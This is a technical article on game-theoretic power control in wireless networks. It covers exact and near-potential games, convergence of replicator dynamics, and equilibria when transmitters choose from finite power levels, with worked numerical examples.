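$$\frac{dp_{ks}}{dt}=p_{ks}\,(v_{ks}-\bar v_k),\qquad v_{ks}=\frac{b_sg_{ks}}{n_s+\sum_jg_{js}p_{js}} .$$

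Here $\bar v_k$ is the average of $v_{ks}$ over channels, weighted by the transmitter's powers. A transmitter can compute $v_{ks}$ from its own gain and SINR, so it doesn't need to know the others' powers. It has to start with positive power on every channel, because under this rule a power of zero stays zero.

Let $q$ be the equilibrium, and measure the distance to it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $H=\sum q_{ks}\log(q_{ks}/p_{ks})$, which is zero only at $p=q$. Under the replicator dynamics, $H$ falls at the rate $\sum(q_{ks}-p_{ks})v_{ks}$. Because $v_{ks}$ is the derivative of the potential $P$ with respect to $p_{ks}$, and $P$ is concave, this rate is at least $P(q)-P(p)$, which is positive away from the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues then show that $P(q)-P(p)$ is at least a positive constant times $H$. So $H$ decreases at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some $c>0$, and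 the time to come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

They also state this exponential rate for convex potentials in general, which is too broad. (Their potential is $-P$, so they minimise it.) Suppose a single transmitter divides one unit of power between two channels and receives a payoff of $-(x-\tfrac12)^4$, where $x$ is its power on the first channel. Near $\tfrac12$, the replicator rule changes $x$ at a speed of about $|x-\tfrac12|^3$, so the distance to $\tfrac12$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$. An exponential rate needs a potential with negative curvature at its maximum, which the logarithms provide in the power game.

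In the simulations, 30 transmitters on 20 channels settled within a few tens of iterations. In a harder test, two users moved at 5 km/h or 15 km/h, which kept changing the gains and therefore the equilibrium. With an update every 3 milliseconds, the powers lagged behind the moving equilibrium by 9 milliseconds at 5 km/h and 6 milliseconds at 15 km/h, while the channels stayed roughly constant for 108 and 36 milliseconds, respectively.

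### Where the exact potential fails

The derivation for one receiver needs the rate to be exactly $\log(1+\text{SINR})$. In a code-division system the SINR carries a processing gain $S>1$, and the rate is $\log(1+S\cdot\text{SINR})$. The cross-derivative of transmitter $i$'s payoff with respect to $p_i$ and $p_j$ is then

$$-\frac{S\,g_ig_j}{\big(T+(S-1)g_ip_i\big)^2}.$$

For transmitter $j$, the denominator contains $g_jp_j$ instead, so the two expressions are equal only where the receiver gets equal power from both transmitters. Yamamoto reports that Neel ruled out an exact potential in this way, although Alpcan and co-authors had proved that the game has a unique equilibrium.

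A best-response potential explains why the equilibrium is unique. In terms of the received powers $x_i=g_ip_i$, transmitter $i$'s best response solves a linear equation, which is also the condition for maximising

$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{S g_i}{c_i}-n\Big)x_i-\frac S2\sum_ix_i^2-\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j$$

over $x_i$. This function is strictly concave for $S>1$, so there is only one equilibrium.

Separate receivers cause a more serious problem. Let each transmitter send to its own receiver, as neighbouring cells or pairs of devices do, and let $T_i=n_i+\sum_jg_{ij}p_j$ be the total at receiver $i$. The cross-derivatives for two links are

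$$\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial p_i\partial p_j}=-\frac{g_{ii}\,g_{ij}}{T_i^2},\qquad \frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial p_i\partial p_j}=-\frac{g_{jj}\,g_{ji}}{T_j^2}.$$

If each receiver picks up the other link's transmitter, the two agree at all powers only if $T_i$ is a constant multiple of $T_j$. The noise and every gain at one receiver would then be the same multiple of those at the other, which amounts to having one receiver. The test is otherwise satisfied only if neither receiver picks up the other link's transmitter. Links with separate receivers therefore generally have no exact potential.

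The game can lack an exact potential even when the links are symmetric. For example, suppose two links have noise 1, own gains of 1 and cross gains of ½. If both players switch between powers 0 and 1 in the four-step test, the payoff changes sum to zero. But if player 1 switches between 0 and 2 while player 2 switches between 0 and 1, the sum is $\log3+\log\tfrac32-\log\tfrac73-\log2\approx-0.036$. The prices cancel in both cases.

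Such a game still has an equilibrium, because each payoff is concave in the player's own power. With two links that interfere with each other, the game again has a quadratic best-response potential, which is strictly concave if $g_{12}g_{21}<g_{11}g_{22}$. With three or more links, a quadratic best-response potential exists only if the gains satisfy certain relations, which randomly drawn gains almost never do.

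### Games that are close to a potential game

If the interference between links is weak, their game may nearly have an exact potential. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, call a function $\phi$ an $\alpha$-potential if the change in $\phi$ differs from a player's gain by at most $\alpha$ whenever that player alone moves. At a maximiser of $\phi$, no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by moving alone. As with an exact potential, players who ignore small gains stop after finitely many moves, but here they must ignore gains of up to $\alpha+\varepsilon$, because a gain of $\alpha$ or less may not raise $\phi$.

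For players who choose from intervals, the error comes from the mismatch in the cross-derivatives. If the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and the longest interval has length $D$, Rokade and colleagues construct an $\alpha$-potential with

$$\alpha=\frac{D^2}{2}\max_{i,\,p}\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial p_i\partial p_j}-\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial p_i\partial p_j}\right|.$$

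For the two symmetric links above, the cross-derivatives differ by at most 0.101. With powers from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is about 0.05, which is small compared with the rate of 0.69 that a transmitter gets at full power when the other is silent. With powers from 0 to 4, $\alpha$ is 0.81, half of the corresponding rate of 1.61.

A game that differs only slightly from an exact potential game may have no pure equilibrium. If the payoffs in matching pennies are divided by 100, a player's gain from any move is within 0.02 of the gain in a game where every payoff is zero, which has an exact potential. The scaled game still has no pure equilibrium, although nobody can gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy. For finite games, *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) shows how to find the nearest potential game by convex optimisation. If no player's gain from a move differs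 by more than $\delta$ between the two games, players who keep making improvements end up among profiles from which nobody can gain more than $\delta$ times the number of profiles. For two GSM phones with fifteen power levels each, that limit is $225\,\delta$.

An approximation designed for power control drops the 1 in $\log(1+S\cdot\text{SINR})$. Each rate is then the logarithm of the SINR plus a constant, which, as noted earlier, gives an exact potential even with separate receivers. If transmitter $i$ pays a price $c_i$ per unit of power, the potential is $\sum_i(\log p_i-c_ip_i)$, which is maximized at $p_i=1/c_i$ if the power limits allow it. *Near-Optimal Power Control in Wireless Networks* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses this to set prices. A planner who wants transmitter $i$ to use power $p_i^*$ charges it $1/p_i^*$ per unit. The transmitters respond to their true payoffs,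 but they should end up near the planned powers.

How near the powers get to the target depends on $\varepsilon=\tfrac1S\sum_i1/\text{SINR}_i^{\min}$, where $\text{SINR}_i^{\min}$ is the SINR of transmitter $i$ when it sends at its minimum power and all the others at their maximum. Candogan and colleagues prove that continuous-time best responses end up at a distance from the target of at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the maximum power. This bound holds for any processing gain and any channel gains, but it can be too loose to be useful. In one of their simulations, three transmitters with powers from 1 to 10 had targets of 5. With a processing gain of 50 and the simulation's average channel gains (3 to a transmitter's own receiver and 1 to the others), the bound is 9.2, which excludes no power in the range. Solving for the equilibrium with those gains gives powers of about 4.93. In a simulation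 with ten transmitters and prices meant to maximise the total rate, that rate stayed within about 3% of the best value found, even at small processing gains.

The bound also requires a positive minimum power, which Candogan and colleagues assume, because $\varepsilon$ is infinite if a transmitter can be silent. The approximation can't describe an equilibrium in which some transmitters are silent, because $\log p_i$ goes to $-\infty$ as $p_i$ goes to zero. In the two-player example with prices 0.2 and 0.25, it predicts that both players use their full power of 4, but player 2 is silent at the true equilibrium.

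Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Power Control for Equal-Priority NGSO Mega-Constellation Coexistence*, use a different approximation for two satellite operators that serve the same area on the same frequencies. Each operator divides its power among 20 beams, which do not interfere with each other. The candidate potential is the sum, over both operators' beams, of the logarithm of the total power that each beam's user receives. When one operator changes its powers, this sum changes by as much as that operator's payoff does, plus an error term from the interference that reaches the other operator's users. The error term vanishes as the cross-gains go to zero, and Yuan and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to the largest cross-gain divided by both the smallest own gain and the minimum power per beam.

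They caution that the bound does not ensure that the potential rises with every profitable move, since the potential may fall when the gain is smaller than the error. They don't claim that the approximation is tight in their simulations, and the bound is far from tight with their parameters. When the two satellites are almost in line as seen from the ground, the largest ratio of cross-gain to own gain is 0.99, and the bound exceeds 110,000 bits per second per hertz, while an operator's entire payoff is below 200.

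Yuan and colleagues therefore prove uniqueness and convergence without using the potential. They show that water-filling best responses shrink the distance between any two profiles if the combined strength of the cross-gains is below a threshold. With one beam per operator, this condition is again $g_{12}g_{21}<g_{11}g_{22}$. All 50 simulated cases with ordinary satellite positions met the condition. Only 19 of 50 did in the nearly aligned positions, but best responses converged in all 50, after 24 rounds on average.

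Weak interference makes the approximation accurate, but it also means that adjusting power gains little. In ordinary positions, the equilibrium raised the operators' total payoff by 0.06% compared with when they ignored each other's interference. In the nearly aligned positions, it raised the total by 3.91% and reached 56.5% of the total payoff under the best centralised solution.

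## Finite power levels and the existence of a pure equilibrium

Suppose each transmitter must pick its power from a finite list of levels in the original interval, with the payoffs unchanged. If the game on the interval has an exact potential $P$, then $P$ restricted to the remaining profiles is an exact potential for the new game. The definition of an exact potential requires one equation for each player, each pair of that player's strategies and each choice by the others, and removing strategies only deletes some of these equations. Since finitely many profiles remain, $P$ has a maximum among them, and any profile that maximizes $P$ is a pure equilibrium.

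The existence argument works for any finite number of power levels with any spacing, and each transmitter can have its own list of levels. If a GSM phone's outputs are off by up to 3 dB, its list differs from the nominal one but is still finite.

For example, let three transmitters send to one receiver, with all gains and the noise equal to 1 and a price of 0.25 per unit of power. Each either stays silent or sends at power 3. The potential is $\log(1+\sum_jp_j)-\tfrac14\sum_jp_j$, which is 0 if nobody sends, 0.636 if one does, 0.446 if two do and 0.053 if all three do. So every profile with exactly one sender is an equilibrium.

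Weighted, ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials also carry over, because their definitions compare every pair of a player's strategies too. But best-response potentials may not carry over. For example, matching pennies could have a third option, walking away, which pays 2 whatever the other player does. Walking away would always be the best response, and the number of players who walk away would be a best-response potential. Removing that option leaves ordinary matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. So the best-response potential of the code-division game in the previous section doesn't guarantee an equilibrium on a list of levels, although there may be one for another reason.

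### Existence from convexity

Games between links with separate receivers generally have no exact potential, but on an interval they still have pure equilibria by the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem (1952). Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman (2009), in *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games*, apply it to a game in which each transmitter maximises its packet success rate divided by its power. The theorem, which the first section stated for intervals, holds for any non-empty, compact and convex strategy sets, provided each payoff is continuous, and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy.

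MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets the proof as an exercise, with the hint that it closely resembles Nash's. For each profile $s$, take the set of all profiles in which every player plays a best response to $s$. This set is non-empty because a continuous payoff has a maximum on a compact set. It is convex because, for a quasi-concave payoff, any strategy between two best responses is also a best response. By continuity, if a sequence of profiles converges and best responses to them converge too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the profiles. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's from functions to maps whose values are sets, then gives a profile that belongs to its own set and is therefore an equilibrium.

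One can weaken the continuity condition but not drop it. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) repeats an example by Maurice Sion in which two players choose numbers from $[0,1]$. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 by choosing 0 when player 2's number is at most ½, or by choosing 1 when it is above ½. Otherwise neither wins anything. The strategy sets are convex and the payoffs quasi-concave, but there is no pure equilibrium because player 1 can always switch to a winning number and player 2 can always switch to one that avoids the loss.

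A finite set of power levels is compact, and every payoff on it is continuous because the levels are isolated points. The set is not convex if it has more than one level, so a continuous map of the set into itself may have no fixed point. For example, every continuous map of $[0,3]$ into itself has a fixed point, but the map that swaps the two levels of $\{0,3\}$ has none. The existence theorem for exact potential games requires only compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, so it also guarantees a pure equilibrium when the strategy sets are finite.

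### Three links in a ring

Now take three links, each with its own receiver. Receiver 1 picks up interference only from transmitter 2, receiver 2 only from transmitter 3, and receiver 3 only from transmitter 1. All gains that are not zero equal 1, as does the noise. Each transmitter chooses a power from 0 to 3 and receives

$$u_i=\log\Big(1+\frac{p_i}{1+p_{i+1}}\Big)-0.25\,p_i,$$

where $p_4$ means $p_1$. The marginal payoff is $1/(1+p_i+p_{i+1})-0.25$, which is zero when $p_i=3-p_{i+1}$. This is the best response, and it always lies between 0 and 3.

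At an equilibrium, $p_1=3-p_2$, $p_2=3-p_3$ and $p_3=3-p_1$. The first two equations give $p_1=p_3$, and the third then gives $p_1=1.5$. So the only equilibrium on the interval is $(1.5,1.5,1.5)$, where each link receives 0.095.

If the only power levels are 0 and 3, a link's payoff from sending is 0.636 when the next link is silent and −0.190 when the next link sends, and its payoff from silence is 0. Each link's best response is therefore to do the opposite of the next one. If link 1 sends at an equilibrium, link 2 must be silent, so link 3 must send, so link 1 must be silent, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out an equilibrium in which link 1 is silent, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

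The best responses can instead cycle from (3, 0, 0) through (3, 3, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 3, 3), (0, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 3), and back to (3, 0, 0). Yamamoto gives a cycle of the same form for three links that each choose between two channels. Each receiver gets more interference from one of the other two transmitters than from the other, and these stronger interferers form a ring. At least two links must share a channel, and whenever two do, one of them would do better sharing with the third.

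Each link's payoff in the ring is concave in its own power, and it still has a single peak when power is restricted to the finite list of levels. Single-peaked payoffs therefore do not guarantee a pure equilibrium when the strategy sets are not convex.

We can also see in three ways that the ring has no exact potential. The gains in the six-step cycle sum to 2.48 instead of zero. On the interval, the cross-derivatives for links 1 and 2 differ, since link 1's payoff gives $-1/(1+p_1+p_2)^2$ and link 2's gives zero because it doesn't depend on $p_1$. Finally, an exact potential on the interval would carry over to the list $\{0,3\}$ and give it a pure equilibrium, which it doesn't have. By the same argument, if restricting any game's strategies to finite lists leaves no pure equilibrium, the original game has no exact or ordinal potential.

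### Finer grids

Spacing the levels more closely does not necessarily restore the equilibrium. Divide the range from 0 to 3 into $k$ equal steps. If the next link's power is on this grid, so is 3 minus that power, so best responses on the grid are the same as on the interval. Any equilibrium on the grid is therefore also an equilibrium on the interval, where the only one is $(1.5,1.5,1.5)$. The grid contains 1.5 only if $k$ is even, so the game has no pure equilibrium when $k$ is odd.

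Approximate equilibria do survive. Let $h=3/k$ be the step. For odd $k$, the two levels nearest 1.5 are $1.5+h/2$ and $1.5-h/2$. If links 1 and 3 use the higher one and link 2 the lower one, links 1 and 2 are playing best responses, and link 3 can gain only

$$\frac h4-\log\Big(1+\frac h4\Big)<\frac{h^2}{32}.$$

No profile on an odd grid does better, because at least one link must be a full step or more from its best response.

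| Levels | Step | Pure equilibrium | Largest gain at the best profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | none | 0.190 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0.027 |
| 16 | 0.2 | none | 0.0012 |
| 17 | 0.1875 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| 302 | about 0.01 | none | 0.000003 |

With 16 levels, the remaining gain is about 1% of a link's payoff at the equilibrium on the interval, which is probably too small to concern most engineers.

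The links may not reach such a profile by taking turns playing best responses. Suppose they move in the order 3, 2, 1. Link 3 moves to $3-p_1$, link 2 then moves to $p_1$, and link 1 then moves to $3-p_1$. Link 1's power alternates forever between its starting value and 3 minus that value, unless it starts at 1.5. If it starts at 0 or 3, the gains stay at 0.190 or more, so ignoring smaller gains doesn't stop the cycle. The cycle also occurs on the interval. Smaller moves can work better. If all three links start at zero power and each in turn raises its power to 1.5, every move is profitable and they reach the equilibrium.

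### Randomised powers

Randomising over the power levels restores convexity, because the set of probability distributions over them is convex. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so Nash's theorem on mixed equilibria is a special case of the convexity theorem, as Lasaulce and colleagues note.

*Power allocation with stackelberg game in femtocell networks* (2014) studies a game in which a base station first sets prices and users of small cells then choose their powers. When the powers come from a finite list, the paper relies on mixed equilibria among the users and proves that the whole game has an equilibrium with deterministic prices and randomised powers.

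The ring with levels 0 and 3 has no pure equilibrium, and in its only mixed equilibrium each link sends with probability 0.77. Each link is then indifferent between sending and staying silent, so its expected payoff is zero, the same as if it never sent.

### Rings with an even number of links

A ring of four links always has a pure equilibrium on a grid that contains 0 and 3, because the links can alternate between full power and zero power. A ring of three links cannot alternate this way.

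The general result behind this is Topkis's 1979 proof that supermodular games have pure equilibria. A game is supermodular if each player gains more from raising its own strategy when the others raise theirs, and submodular if it gains less. The strategy sets must be compact sets of numbers but need not be convex, so finite sets qualify. Lasaulce and colleagues mention a power-control game in which a linear price removes quasi-concavity but leaves the game supermodular.

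They state the theorem for submodular games as well, which is too broad. The ring is submodular, because more power from the next link makes a link's own power less useful, yet with levels 0 and 3 it has no pure equilibrium. The statement is correct for two players, because reversing the order of one player's strategies makes a submodular game supermodular. So two links that interfere with each other have a pure equilibrium for every pair of lists of power levels, with or without an exact potential. The same argument works for a ring with an even number of links if we reverse the order for every second link.

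### Prices that remove equilibria

A finite game with an exact potential $P$ still has a pure equilibrium if we charge each player an amount that depends only on that player's own strategy. Subtracting all the charges from $P$ gives an exact potential for the new game. The same works for a weighted potential if we first divide each player's charge by that player's weight. The other weaker potentials don't guarantee a pure equilibrium after such charges.

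Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, study agents that announce priority levels. The agents might be vehicles at a crossing without signals, or transmitters contending for a channel. Agents with higher levels go first, and a fixed rule settles ties. In the smallest case, two agents, A and B, each choose level 0 or 1, and A goes first in a tie. An agent loses 1 if it goes second, and each agent also loses $c$ times its level.

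| Profile (A, B) | Who gains by moving | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | B raises its level and goes first | $1-c$ |
| (0, 1) | A raises its level and wins the tie | $1-c$ |
| (1, 1) | B lowers its level, since it goes second anyway | $c$ |
| (1, 0) | A lowers its level and still wins the tie | $c$ |

At $c=0$, the last two gains are zero, so (1, 1) and (1, 0) are equilibria. At any price strictly between 0 and 1, all four gains are positive, so there is no pure equilibrium. At $c=1$ or more, (0, 0) is an equilibrium. The four gains always sum to 2, so the game has no exact potential at any price. At $c=0$ it does have a generalised ordinal potential, the sum of the levels, because an agent can gain only by raising its level. But a generalised ordinal potential puts no condition on moves that leave the mover's payoff unchanged, and any positive price makes those moves profitable.

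Lin and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists when the price $c$ is between 0 and 1, for any number of agents and levels, as long as at least two agents are in conflict and ties follow a single ranking of the agents. If everyone is at level 0, an agent that loses a tie gains by raising its level. Otherwise, take the lowest-ranked agent at the highest level in use. In an equilibrium, this agent must lose a place if it goes down one level, since otherwise it would go down to save $c$. So some conflicting agent one level below must outrank it, and that agent gains at least $1-c$ by moving up.

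Their example with eight vehicles and three power levels has three pure equilibria at price 0, none at prices between 0 and 1, and one at every price from 4 upwards. For prices from 1 up to 4, they found equilibria only at exactly 1 and 3.

The rule for ties matters. With three agents, two levels and ties broken so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, everyone choosing level 1 is an equilibrium at every price below 1. With two levels and ties settled by a coin toss, the game has an exact potential, so a pure equilibrium exists at every price.

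### When a coarse list helps

Restricting powers to a finite list can also create an equilibrium that the game with continuous powers lacks. With successive interference cancellation, the receiver subtracts each signal before decoding the next. St Jean and Jabbari (2006), in *On Wireless Game-Theoretic Power Control with Successive Interference Cancellation*, fixed the decoding order and proved that the game with continuous powers has a unique equilibrium. St Jean and Jabbari (2009), in *On game-theoretic power control under successive interference cancellation*, let the order vary and proved that the continuous game has no symmetric equilibrium. In their simulations with discrete powers, an equilibrium was likely to exist if the levels were not too finely spaced, but they did not prove that one always exists.

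A simplified model, which is not theirs, shows how coarse levels can help. Two transmitters have gains of 1 and powers from 0 to 3, with noise of 1 and a price of 0.25. The receiver decodes the stronger signal first, with the weaker one as interference, then subtracts the stronger signal and decodes the weaker one without interference. If the powers are equal, a coin toss decides the order.

On the interval, this game has no pure equilibrium. If both transmitters use the same positive power $p$, each has an expected payoff of $\tfrac12\log(1+2p)-p/4$. Either one can avoid interference for certain by lowering its power slightly, which raises its payoff to almost $\log(1+p)-p/4$. If the powers differ, the weaker transmitter gains by raising its power closer to the stronger one's while staying below it. If both are silent, either gains by sending.

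When the power levels are $\{0,1,2,3\}$, a transmitter must lower its power by at least one full unit to go below the other's level. When both use power 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.299. A transmitter that switched alone would get 0 from silence, 0.193 from power 2 and 0.166 from power 3, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium. With evenly spaced levels from 0 to 3, there is a pure equilibrium for every number of levels from two to nine except six. With ten or more levels, there is none.

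## Finite power levels and equilibria that do not maximise the potential

If we restrict each player's interval to a finite list of strategies, the game still has an exact potential and an equilibrium. On intervals, every equilibrium maximises the potential if the potential is concave and differentiable. With finite lists, an equilibrium may not maximise the potential, even if the potential is strictly concave on the intervals, because the lists may leave out the smaller moves that would have led players away from that equilibrium.

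### Two strategies each

Ui shows the failure in a game where both players receive

$$v(x_1,x_2)=-x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1x_2+\frac{x_1}{3}+\frac{x_2}{2}.$$

Both players receive the same payoff $v$, so $v$ is an exact potential. It is strictly concave because its second derivative is −2 in each player's own strategy and its cross derivative is 1. If both players choose from $[0,1]$, setting the marginal payoffs to zero gives $x_1=(x_2+\tfrac13)/2$ and $x_2=(x_1+\tfrac12)/2$. The only equilibrium is $(\tfrac7{18},\tfrac49)$, where $v$ is about 0.176.

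Now let each player choose only 0 or 1. The common payoff is then

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1=0$ | 0 | −1/2 |
| $x_1=1$ | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, but only (0, 0) maximises the potential. At (0, 0), player 1 would lose 2/3 by switching alone and player 2 would lose 1/2. At (1, 1), switching alone would lower player 1's payoff from −1/6 to −1/2 and player 2's from −1/6 to −2/3. If both switched from (1, 1) together, each would gain 1/6.

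On the interval, neither player would stay at (1, 1). Player 1's best response to 1 is 2/3, and any level between 1/3 and 1 is better for them than 1. Player 2's best response is 3/4, and any level between 1/2 and 1 is an improvement. But either player would do worse by moving alone to 0 than by staying at 1.

### The two transmitters again

The same thing happens to the two transmitters with prices 0.2 and 0.25. With all gains and the noise equal to 1, their potential is

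$$P(p_1,p_2)=\log(1+p_1+p_2)-0.2\,p_1-0.25\,p_2,$$

and on the interval from 0 to 4 the only equilibrium is (4, 0). At whole-number powers the potential has these values, with player 1's power in the rows and player 2's in the columns:

| $p_1$ \ $p_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.443 | 0.599 | 0.636 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.649 | 0.686 | 0.659 | 0.592 |
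| 2 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 0.709 | 0.642 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.759 | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.646 | 0.529 | 0.397 |

Player 1 moves within a column and player 2 within a row. An equilibrium is a cell with the highest potential in both its row and its column, where only the listed power levels are compared.

If the list of power levels is {0, 4}, only the four corners remain. The potential is 0.809 at (4, 0), 0.609 at (0, 4), 0.397 at (4, 4) and 0 at (0, 0). If one player deviates from (4, 0) or (0, 4), the potential falls to 0 or 0.397, so both are equilibria. The other two corners are not, because either player gains by sending at (0, 0) and by going silent at (4, 4).

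The list {0, 2, 4} adds a third equilibrium, (2, 2). Each entry below is the change in the mover's payoff.

| Profile | Potential | Player 1 moves | Player 2 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0) | 0.809 | to 2: −0.111; to 0: −0.809 | to 2: −0.164; to 4: −0.412 |
| (2, 2) | 0.709 | to 0: −0.111; to 4: −0.064 | to 0: −0.011; to 4: −0.164 |
| (0, 4) | 0.609 | to 2: −0.064; to 4: −0.212 | to 2: −0.011; to 0: −0.609 |

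None of the other six profiles is an equilibrium. Player 1 gains by adding 2 units at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and player 2 gains by dropping 2 units at (4, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 4).

On the interval, each player's best response to any whole-number power is also a whole number, so it is still available when all five levels are allowed. The only equilibrium is therefore (4, 0), as on the interval.

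The equilibrium (2, 2) is much worse for the transmitters than its potential suggests. Player 1 receives 0.111 and player 2 receives 0.011, a total of 0.122, compared with 0.609 at (0, 4) and 0.809 at (4, 0). Adding a middle power level therefore creates the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff of the three.

### A ridge that nobody can follow alone

When the two powers add up to 4, the potential is $\log5-0.8-0.05\,p_2$, so it rises by 0.05 for each unit of power that passes from player 2 to player 1. These profiles lie on the table's diagonal from top right to bottom left. The potential falls on both sides of this diagonal once the total is well above or below the best value. To move along the diagonal, one player has to lower its power while the other raises its own by the same amount. A player moving alone changes the total and so leaves the diagonal.

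With power levels spaced 1 apart, a player can gain by leaving the ridge. From (2, 2), player 2 lowers its power to 1 and gains 0.027, then player 1 raises its power to 3 and gains 0.023. The resulting profile, (3, 1), is on the ridge, and its potential is 0.05 higher than at (2, 2). The eight alternating moves from (0, 4) to (4, 0) on the interval all used whole-number powers, so they are available here too.

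With steps of 2, player 2 would lose 0.011 by going from 2 to 0, and player 1 would then gain 0.111 by going from 2 to 4. Together the moves would raise the potential by 0.1, but player 2 doesn't make the first one because it is a loss. The other order is worse, since player 1 would lose 0.064 by moving first.

In Ui's example the ridge runs in the other direction, because each player wants to choose a lower number when the other does. If both choose the same number $t$, the payoff is $\tfrac56t-t^2$. As $t$ decreases, the payoff rises from −1/6 at $t=1$ to 0.174 at $t=\tfrac5{12}$, then falls to 0 at $t=0$.

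Players who both received $\min(x_1,x_2)$ could also get stuck at an equilibrium that did not maximise the potential, even when each chose from an interval. The ridge in that game had a kink, so no move by a single player was profitable, however small. With finite power levels the ridge is smooth, and the players are stuck only because the steps available to them are too large.

### The step of the proof that fails

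On intervals, the proof first uses small single-player moves to show that, at an equilibrium $x$ and for any other profile $y$,

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i-x_i)\le0 .$$

When power levels come from a finite list, players can't make arbitrarily small moves, so this inequality doesn't follow. We know only that a whole step to another level brings no gain. Because $P$ is concave, its change over a step of length $h$ is at most $h$ times its initial rate of change, so $P$ can rise at the start of a step and still be lower at the end.

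Take $x=(0,4)$ and $y=(4,0)$, with power levels {0, 2, 4}. At $x$ the derivative of $P$ is $\tfrac15-0.2=0$ in player 1's power and $\tfrac15-0.25=-0.05$ in player 2's. Going from $x$ to $y$ changes player 2's power by −4, so the product of player 2's derivative and this change is 0.2, but the proof requires that product to be at most zero.

The rest of the proof still works because it concerns the function $P$ on the interval, which the list doesn't change. The two players' rates add up to 0.2, so by concavity $P(4,0)-P(0,4)$ is at most 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 because $P$ is linear along the ridge. Ui accordingly describes the restricted potential as concave "in a naive sense", which isn't enough to make every equilibrium a maximiser.

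### First-order conditions

On the interval, one can find the equilibria by setting each marginal payoff to zero, or checking its sign at the ends. With finitely many power levels, this method can miss equilibria. On {0, 2, 4}, the equilibria are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), but only (4, 0) satisfies the first-order conditions. The other two fail because player 2's marginal payoff is −0.05 and player 2 could use less power.

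The first-order conditions can also miss the only equilibrium, even when it maximises the potential. *A Note on Solving Discretely-Constrained Nash-Cournot Games via Complementarity* (2020) gives an example in which two players choose whole numbers between 0 and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and both receive $x_1+x_2$. Each player's best choice is 1, the largest whole number allowed. Because the marginal payoff is 1 everywhere, the first-order conditions hold only at the upper limit $1+\varepsilon$, which is not a whole number. A solver that requires whole numbers as well as these conditions therefore finds no solution.

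Conclusions drawn from first-order conditions can also fail on a finite list of powers. On the interval, transmitters with different price-to-gain ratios can't both use intermediate powers in equilibrium, since each would need the total to equal its own target. On the list, both do at (2, 2). *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) has a similar result for a game in which players submit positions and each wants the weighted average of these to be close to its own target. If the targets differ, at most one player submits a position in the interior of the allowed set, and the others exaggerate to its boundary. The proof sets two players' derivatives to zero, which requires strategies that vary continuously.

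When strategies are discrete, a range replaces the equation for a best response. Todd (2013), in *Computation, Multiplicity, and Comparative Statics of Cournot Equilibria in Integers*, applies this to firms that must produce whole numbers of units, with a linear price and quadratic costs. A quadratic profit is symmetric about its peak, so any whole number within ½ of the peak is a best response. For a given total output, this gives a lower and an upper bound on each firm's output. Todd then searches for a total that outputs within these bounds can add up to.

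### Which joint moves an equilibrium leaves unchecked

For some potentials, discrete convex analysis gives the exact joint moves one must check, besides the single-player ones, to be sure of a maximum. Murota (2022), in *Discrete Convex Analysis*, describes the M♮-concave ("M-natural-concave") functions on whole-number grids. A grid point maximises such a function if and only if the function's value cannot be raised by moving one coordinate up or down one step, or by moving one coordinate up a step and another down a step. This test also gives an algorithm, which keeps making the best of these moves until none helps (*Note on Minimization of Quasi M♮-convex Functions*, 2023).

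The potential of the power game belongs to this class if the transmitters have equal gains and evenly spaced levels with the same step $h$. Murota gives a test based on second differences. For transmitters $i$ and $j$, the second difference is the change in $P$ when both go up a step, minus the changes when each goes up alone. Here it equals

$$\log(T+2h)-2\log(T+h)+\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total received power including noise. This is negative and the same for every pair, also when $i=j$, which is enough to pass the test. So if an equilibrium of this game doesn't maximise the potential, then moving one step of power from some transmitter to another raises it. From (0, 4) one such exchange leads to (2, 2), and a second leads to (4, 0).

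If the gains differ, lowering one transmitter's power by one step and raising another's by one step changes the total received power, and the potential fails Murota's test. With gains of 1 and 2, for example, the first transmitter would have to lower its power by two steps for each step that the second adds to keep the total constant.

*A Note on Discrete Convexity and Local Optimality* (Ui, 2005) explains how the kind of concavity determines which moves to check. For L♮-concave functions, another of Murota's classes, the extra moves are those in which any group of players goes up together or down together. Ui's example is of this kind, and the joint move from (1, 1) to (0, 0) is the one the equilibrium condition does not cover. For a broader class that goes back to Miller (1971), one has to check every combination of players going up, going down and staying put.

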